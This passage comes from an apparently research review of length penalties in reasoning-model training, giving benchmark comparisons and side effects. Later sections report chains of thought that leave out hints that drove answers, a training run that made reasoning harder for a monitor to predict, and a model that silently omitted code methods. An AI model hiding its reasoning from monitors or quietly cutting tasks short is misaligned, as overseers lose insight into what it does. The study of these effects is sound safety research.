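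- GRPO's original loss, with no length term
- *DAPO*'s version of the loss, which averages over all the tokens in a group, also with no length term
- Arora and Zanette's sigmoid
- ALP, which scales the penalty by pass rate
- *DRPO*, which gives shorter right answers more weight but never pushes against a right answer

Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained with only *DAPO*'s loss and ALP. All runs had a cap of 16,000 tokens, and each model trained for the same number of steps at every penalty strength. In testing, the models answered each question 64 times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, and 16 times on MATH-500.

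In many of these settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The 1.5B model followed this pattern on all four maths benchmarks with all three length terms, and on two code benchmarks after separate training on code. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where it scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens under ALP, but only 19.5% with responses of over 12,000 tokens without a length term. The sampling error on that 5.2-point difference is about 1.3 points, so sampling noise doesn't explain it, though variation between training runs of the same method might.

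Nohara and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drops in accuracy on the 1.5B model. Strong penalties still lowered accuracy when every run had the same computing time, so the shortest policies weren't worse merely because they had processed fewer tokens. Accuracy also still declined at long lengths when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation wasn't the cause.

Accuracy doesn't always peak at an intermediate length. Qwen3-1.7B did about as well or slightly better without a penalty as at its best ALP setting. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is harder and that even the models' longest responses were too short to reach the peak. This explanation is doubtful for the 4B model, whose longest responses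 seem to have scored slightly better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Either way, a developer who tuned the penalty on AIME 2024 would have chosen the wrong length for AIME 2025.

They also failed to reproduce the results of GFPO, a method that trains only on the shortest half of each group of responses. Responses grew longer with GFPO than without it. Their explanation is that discarding long responses also discards the long wrong answers, so training doesn't discourage them.

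*When More Is Less* finds the same rise and fall in other models. It also finds that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks as models become more capable. A penalty strength that suits one model may therefore not suit its successor.

### Single answers and majority votes

Nohara and colleagues found that as responses grew longer, the most common answer to each question was right more often, even at lengths where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Average accuracy does not show this benefit of longer responses.

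An illustrative pair of questions shows how both can happen:

| Policy | Question 1: right | Question 2: right | Question 2: commonest wrong answer | Average accuracy | Questions with the right commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Long responses | 65% | 45% | 20% | 55% | 2 of 2 |

With longer reasoning, the second policy gives the right answer to question 2 more often than any other answer. More of its responses to question 1 also differ from the most common answer, perhaps because a longer chain has more chances for error. In the experiments, the share of answers that differed from the most common one rose at long lengths. For most models, it was also high at very short lengths, where no answer had become dominant.

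For a user who takes one answer, the shorter policy is better. A system that samples many answers and returns the most common one (majority voting) may do better with the longer policy. Voting uses far more tokens than a single answer, though, and a fair comparison gives both policies the same number of tokens. At the lengths Qwen3-4B-Base reached, 16 long responses use as many tokens as 29 short ones. The extra votes make the short policy's result more stable, but they can't fix the result on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

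The figures for the most common answer use all 16 or 64 samples, so they are weak evidence about a vote of three. Voting also works only when a program can match the answers, which rules out essays and advice. Within those limits, developers who plan to use voting should tune the length penalty on voted answers, because tuning on single answers would probably make the responses too short.

### Testing across token budgets

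Which method performs best can depend on the limit on response length during testing. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested each model with limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Their experiments took about 200,000 GPU hours, mostly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Kimi's length term did best when tests limited responses to 2,000 tokens, because its responses were the most likely to fit. At 32,000 tokens, the same training led to a collapse in reasoning, while LASER's accuracy fell early in training and later recovered. A tight test limit therefore favors aggressive shortening and cuts off the responses of the model that the shortened one is supposed to match, as in ALP's 4,096-token tests.

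Wu, Xu and colleagues also tracked the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately. A falling average length can mean that the policy is shortening its correct responses or that it is stopping sooner on problems it fails, and only separate figures show which.

Training had two stages under every reward tested. Average length first fell steeply, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, then stayed nearly flat while accuracy improved or recovered. Stopping a run when length levels off may therefore understate the accuracy a method can reach. It may also overstate that accuracy, because some of the collapses described in the previous section began only after hundreds of stable training steps.

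### Which problems and responses to train on

In most of their experiments, Wu, Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a target of 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. They split the training problems into easier ones, which the model solved in more than half of its attempts, and harder ones. Training on only the harder problems made response length collapse and accuracy fall. Training on only the easier problems was stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

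They attribute the failure on hard problems to a penalty on the length of wrong answers. Their reward gives a wrong answer 0 at any length, so it has no such penalty. They note in an appendix that a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 when it is the only one in a group of four responses, compared with 0.58 when three are right. On hard problems, a few right answers therefore dominate the update, and the target ensures that all of them are short.

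Sampling more responses per problem, up to 24, shortened responses sooner and raised accuracy on the maths benchmarks, but hardly at all on code. It mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

The researchers also tried leaving some of the zero-reward responses out of the update:

| Responses left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Length collapses after about 400 steps |
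| Overlong right answers and short wrong answers | Length collapses |
| All overlong responses | After about 200 steps, responses overrun the target and are mostly wrong |
| Overlong right answers | Responses are longer and more accurate |

In the group of four, A and B meet the target and score 1, while C is too long and D is wrong. D is the group's only example of a short answer that fails. If the update ignores D, it discourages only C, so the policy learns to favor short responses over long ones. Any method that discards wrong answers to save computation risks the collapse shown in the first row.

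The best tradeoff came from capping generation at 4,000 tokens, the same as the target length. This supports *DLER*'s case for simple truncation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues lost much more accuracy with a similar cap, but they used neither the easier problems nor the larger groups that Wu, Xu and colleagues recommend.

### Shorter reasoning without a length term

A reward for correctness can shorten responses considerably if the training problems are solvable. Fatemi and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with PPO on just eight problems from the MATH training set. A correct boxed answer scored 1, an incorrect one −0.5, and a response without a boxed answer −1. Each table cell shows accuracy and average tokens, with four answers per question.

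| Benchmark | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% / 4,842 | 81.0% / 1,965 | 92.9% / 3,718 | 90.3% / 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% / 12,104 | 30.0% / 6,752 | 53.3% / 10,510 | 51.7% / 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% / 7,847 | 69.4% / 2,936 | 89.4% / 5,674 | 88.1% / 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% / 2,597 | 53.1% / 821 | 50.7% / 1,093 | 58.1% / 701 |
| Average | 57.0% / 6,848 | 58.4% / 3,119 | 71.6% / 5,249 | 72.1% / 3,149 |

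Fatemi and colleagues say they cut length by 54% and 40% in two models while preserving accuracy. Average accuracy did rise for both models, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both models lost accuracy on all three maths benchmarks, and the losses on MATH-500 are too large to be sampling noise.

Part of the MMLU-STEM gain may come from formatting, since the reward penalized responses without a boxed answer. Scoring rules alone can change measured accuracy. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts answers from a model's output, the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

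The reward contains no length term, but the PPO loss still reinforces short right answers more strongly than long ones. PPO passes credit for the final reward back through the response, shrinking it by 5% per token at the usual setting. The total credit comes to about 20 times the reward at any length, and the loss averages it over all the tokens. If we ignore PPO's estimate of how well the response should do, a right answer with a reward of 1 gets about 0.01 per token at 2,000 tokens and 0.0025 at 8,000.

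GRPO was less reliable in the same paper. On four problems that the model never solved, all the advantages were zero, so only a penalty for drifting from the original model remained. Responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses are penalized less.

Responses can also shrink because training is unstable. In preliminary runs, Nohara and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of responses, and a 1.7B model's responses became shorter and less accurate. With one update per batch, responses grew longer and accuracy held steady. Wu, Xu and colleagues reused samples to a similar degree, and their model learned faster and became more accurate, but after 400 steps its choices became much more random. They advise against reuse for larger models.

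### The main methods compared

The table collects results from this and earlier sections. Each cell gives the change in tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points. "No control" marks results measured against the starting model.

| Method | Model and test | Against the starting model | Against the same training without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, α = 0.1 | 7B, MATH-500 | −30% / −1.2 | −15% / −0.6 |
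| GR³ | 7B, AIME 2024 | −40% / +7.7 | −28% / +3.0 |
| DDCA | DeepScaleR-1.5B, four maths benchmarks | −32% / −0.3 | −26% / −0.3 |
| CARE | Qwen3-8B, four maths benchmarks | −31% / +6.7 | −8% / +1.0 |
| SWAP | 1.5B, five maths benchmarks | −64% / +5.7 | −39% / +0.9 |
| Penalty on text after the answer | Qwen3-8B, seven benchmarks | −29% / −1.2 | −22% / −1.1 (control lacks the first fine-tuning stage) |
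| Learned conciseness score | Qwen2.5-7B, five benchmarks | not available | −20% / +3.2 (8.1% in relative terms) |
| QGLAS | Qwen3-4B, open-ended tasks | −25% / +11.8 (score) | −32% / +0.3 (score) |
| LEASH, target 12,000 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, four competitions | −26% / −0.9 | no control |
| *DLER* | 7B, tokens on five benchmarks, accuracy on AIME 2024 | −69% / +0.2 | no control |
| PALU | 1.5B, five benchmarks | −66% / +7.6 | no control |
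| Penalty on mastered problems, step 260 | MiMo-7B-RL | −28% / −1.5 | no control |
| Wu, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | −28% / +1.3 | no control |
| PPO on eight problems | 7B, three maths benchmarks | −40% / −1.8 | has no length term |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the models, tests and amounts of training differ. The table omits the lazy penalty of Yuan and colleagues because its savings are averages over training steps.

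The size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline. Seven methods have both comparisons, and six of them show a smaller saving against the control. CARE's saving falls from 31% to 8%. QGLAS is the exception because training on quality alone made responses longer.

Across the eight methods with a control, the length term cut token use by 8% to 39% and changed accuracy by −1.1 to +3.2 points. Cuts of around a third with little or no loss of accuracy look achievable on tasks like these. The evidence for cuts of two thirds is weaker because it comes from *DLER* and PALU, which have no control. All of these figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the researchers who proposed each method and usually show one of its better settings.

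### Larger models and unfamiliar subjects

Almost every row in the table is for a model of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests are in maths. Wu, Xu and colleagues applied their training recipe to models of up to 30 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2025, with eight answers per question. The baseline is each model before this training.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
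|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.3% | 24.6% | −40% |
| 1.7B | 35.0% | 38.8% | −37% |
| 4B-Instruct | 45.4% | 46.7% | −47% |
| 4B-Thinking | 75.8% | 76.3% | −23% |
| 8B | 65.8% | 67.1% | −28% |
| 30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% | 60.8% | −26% |
| 30B-A3B-Thinking | 84.2% | 86.3% | −14% |

No model lost accuracy, although with 30 questions most of these changes are within the noise. The 30B thinking model shortened its responses the least, but its 16,000-token target was loose, since its responses already averaged 17,300 tokens. This result therefore doesn't show that larger models have less to cut. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell for three of the seven models. The largest drop, for the 30B instruct model, was from 83.3% to 76.7%, or two problems.

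The two 30B models were also evaluated on a private test covering ten unnamed domains. The thinking model used 13% fewer tokens, and its average score fell from 30.7% to 30.0%, with losses in eight of the ten domains. The instruct model used 34% fewer tokens, and its average fell from 25.2% to 24.9%. Both losses are small, but the thinking model had gained two points on AIME 2025, so its improvement in maths didn't carry over to its average on this test.

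### Code, open-ended tasks and agents

GR³ and the penalty on mastered problems each shortened responses on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench by about a third, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the benchmark consists of short, self-contained problems, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would do on a large codebase.

QGLAS provides the best evidence for open-ended tasks, but an AI judge scored most of its tests, so "no loss" on those tests means no loss in the judge's scores.

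The acceptable loss in accuracy per step is much smaller for agents, which carry out a task over many steps, than for single questions. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. If shorter reasoning lowers each step to 98%, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time. A one-point loss per step, which most of the benchmarks above couldn't detect, becomes a 15-point loss for the task. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a failed step, so the loss may be smaller, but a test on single questions can't measure that.

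Developers' reports on released models, such as Kimi k1.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, cover larger systems but don't isolate the effect of the length penalty. A drop in token use from one model to the next is even weaker evidence unless the developer documents the cause, because better training data, a stronger base model or a lower default effort setting could also cause the drop.

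## Side effects that final accuracy does not show

A length penalty can change how a model carries out tasks outside its training, even when its maths score holds. The most varied evidence comes from a short study in early 2026 by Luc Feron and a co-author, working under Neel Nanda in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths problems with Arora and Zanette's sigmoid penalty, which lowers the reward for long responses only when they are correct. The penalty applied to both the reasoning and the final answer. Their strongest run cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length.

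Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but each version of the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a modest loss.

### Shortcuts on longer tasks

In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelling ("independant") and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and got the count right 94% of the time. After 100 steps at α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong responses, it had checked a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

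With 100 attempts per model, the paragraph method produced about eight wrong answers, which would account for most of the ten-point drop. The model chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed its plan as well as shortened its wording. The model could still use the word-by-word method, and did so when prompted to work step by step.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it comes from one text with one misspelling. The researchers also compared the trained model with the original, not with a model trained the same way without the penalty, so some of the change may come from reinforcement learning itself.

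A coding test did include that control. Each task was to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the most compressed model did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out every method after it.

None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method had to call the new function, the model's performance recovered fully. They conclude that the model still did the essential part of the task. That seems generous, because the request was for complete, working code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose the missing methods.

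An AI judge that read the reasoning chains also could not tell when the model would leave methods out.

Arora and Zanette found a related change in their own 7B model, which they measured by counting typical phrases in its responses to MATH-500.

| Behaviour | Average per response before training | After training at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a result | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 19.1 | 6.4 |
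| Trying another approach | 6.3 | 2.1 |

These counts fell by 66% to 74%, while response length in the results given earlier fell by 57%, so the model seems to have cut its checks more than the rest of its reasoning. The MATS researchers saw the same tendency during training, when the word "wait" became rarer per token. In their runs, the longest correct answer to a problem usually used "wait" more often per token than the shortest correct answer, so rewarding shorter answers also discouraged backtracking.

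### Shorter refusals and ordinary chat

The MATS researchers also gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. The third was the 7B DeepSeek distill that Arora and Zanette trained. An AI judge separated soft refusals, which give a reason, from hard refusals, which are terse and strict.

In all three models, hard refusals became more common and soft refusals less common. Training at α = 0.4 rather than α = 0 raised the share of hard refusals by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the DeepSeek distill and 3 for Nemotron. (These figures are calculated from the gaps the researchers report in standard deviations.) The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, and not in a consistent direction.

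The models therefore refused about as often as before but explained their refusals less. This is partly because responses got shorter, since a soft refusal becomes a hard one when it loses its explanation. The change still matters because a user with a legitimate question no longer learns what was wrong with the request.

On 100 ordinary chat prompts, an AI judge found almost no difference between Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. The judge looked for confident false statements, wavering, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information. A sample of this size is enough to rule out a large change, but it could miss a small one.

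In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods for shortening reasoning, with less reassuring results. The shortened models often became worse at safety, resisting hallucination or handling several languages, and the damage varied widely between methods. Finding that one reward formula leaves chat unchanged is therefore weak evidence about other formulas. Zeng and colleagues also built a method that cut reasoning length by 19.3% with a much smaller loss of trustworthiness, so shortening doesn't have to cause that much damage.

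### Whether the chain reveals what drove the answer

A reasoning chain is faithful if it states what led the model to its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain would mention it.

Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. They measured the share of answers that switched to the hinted option whose chain of thought contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

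| 7B model | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62.2% |
| Trained at α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| Trained at α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| Trained at α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 30.1% |

They conclude that compression generally makes the chain less faithful, though still more faithful than that of a model without long reasoning. But the lowest score is at α = 0.1, so faithfulness doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises. The table also has no row for α = 0, which would show how much of the fall comes from reinforcement learning without a penalty. A word search may also give long chains higher scores because they have more places for the word to appear.

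### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The MATS researchers found that faithfulness instead rose as the penalty shortened the chains. Rather than a word search, they used an AI judge that counted a chain as faithful only if the chain gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain that mentions the professor's opinion, presents its reasoning as independent and then ends with the professor's answer would count as faithful under Arora and Zanette's rule but not under the MATS rule.

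The two scores can move in opposite directions on the same responses. The figures below are illustrative and cover 100 answers that switched to the hinted option.

| What the chain does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the hint | 40 | 50 |
| Mentions it but claims independent reasoning | 40 | 15 |
| Gives it as a reason | 20 | 35 |

The share that mentions the hint falls from 60% to 50%, while the share that relies on it openly rises from 20% to 35%.

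To test this explanation, the MATS researchers applied their stricter rule to the models Arora and Zanette had trained. Faithfulness rose with α for every kind of hint. When the researchers counted mentions instead, their scores matched the original scores within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model.

Faithfulness scores differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers tried several positions before they could reproduce the earlier results. In their own tests they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Because the scores depend so much on the hint's position, they can't give a general rate of faithfulness, but they can still be used to compare models on identical prompts.

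The stricter rule is closer to what faithfulness means. But a bare mention may be enough for someone who monitors chains for signs of outside influence, so fewer mentions could still make monitoring less effective.

Both studies also count some switches that the hint didn't cause. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a model that follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted answer 85% of the time, and about 6% of those picks are guesses. If it followed the hint only 20% of the time, half of its hinted answers would be guesses. The chains behind those guesses would have no influence from the hint to reveal, yet a hint test would mark them unfaithful. A penalty that made answers more consistent could therefore raise the faithfulness score without making any chain more faithful.

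### Comparing chains of the same length

The rise in faithfulness might only reflect a shift toward shorter chains. If the original model's short chains were already more faithful than its long ones, training it to write more short chains would raise average faithfulness even if chains of a given length became no more faithful.

The MATS researchers tested this by sorting Qwen3-4B's chains into ranges of length. At the same length, chains from models trained with a stronger penalty were more faithful. They then estimated what the change in length alone would have done:

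expected faithfulness = sum over length ranges of (share of chains after training × faithfulness before training)

The illustrative example below uses two ranges.

| Chains | Share before | Share after | Faithful before | Faithful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Long | 80% | 30% | 20% | 33% |

In this example, overall faithfulness rises from 24% to 48.4%, a gain of 24.4 points. If the lengths had changed but the rates had not, it would have reached 34%. The change in length therefore accounts for 10 points, and the other 14.4 points, or 59% of the gain, must come from something else. I chose these numbers to match the real result for the most heavily penalised model, where length did not account for about 59% of the rise.

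The comparison is incomplete because chains of equal length may answer different questions. Before training, short chains probably came mostly from easy questions, while afterwards they came from harder ones too. The researchers also say they haven't shown that length explains the remaining 41%. In every version of the model, faithfulness peaked within the same range of lengths, so a penalty that pushes chains below that range might reduce faithfulness.

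The researchers found no convincing cause for the unexplained part. They searched the model's internal activations for a pattern that tracks faithfulness, but the results were inconclusive. Among chains of similar length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful. The researchers speculate that a model undecided between the correct answer and the hinted one sometimes decides by citing the hint, but they didn't test this.

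A second test had a similar result. The researchers showed each model its own chain and asked whether the hint had been a significant input, both directly and in negated form to cancel any bias toward "yes". When the chain mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to report using it. The same was true when both models read the original model's chains, although the penalised model was then assessing another model's reasoning rather than its own.

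### Chain length and monitoring

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, meaning that a second model can more accurately predict properties of their behaviour, such as whether they cheated on a coding task. This evidence comes mainly from running the same models at different effort settings, with their weights unchanged. Training with a length penalty changes the weights, so it can alter what a chain of thought of any given length contains.

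One of OpenAI's training runs shows that reasoning can lose content without getting shorter. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning chains that made its later actions hard to predict. At first, the chains became much shorter and monitoring became less accurate. After the length levelled off, monitoring accuracy kept falling, and some chains consisted of filler words. The reward targeted content directly, so the run doesn't show what an ordinary length penalty would do.

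Guan and colleagues do expect a length penalty to cause harm in principle, because it teaches the model to omit anything it doesn't need to reach the answer. This may reconcile the MATS results, since a model that relies on a hint has a use for it in its reasoning, but a model that stops copying code early doesn't need to write that decision down.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that developers need because it applies three kinds of length control in the same training setup: a hard cap, L1's exact target and Kimi's group-relative term. According to its title, training for efficient reasoning does not always make the chain of thought less faithful or harder to monitor.

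The faithfulness results from MATS and from Arora and Zanette cover models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and are based on hints in multiple-choice questions. The results may not apply to larger models because, as OpenAI points out, they can do more of their reasoning in internal activations and so may need to write less of it down.
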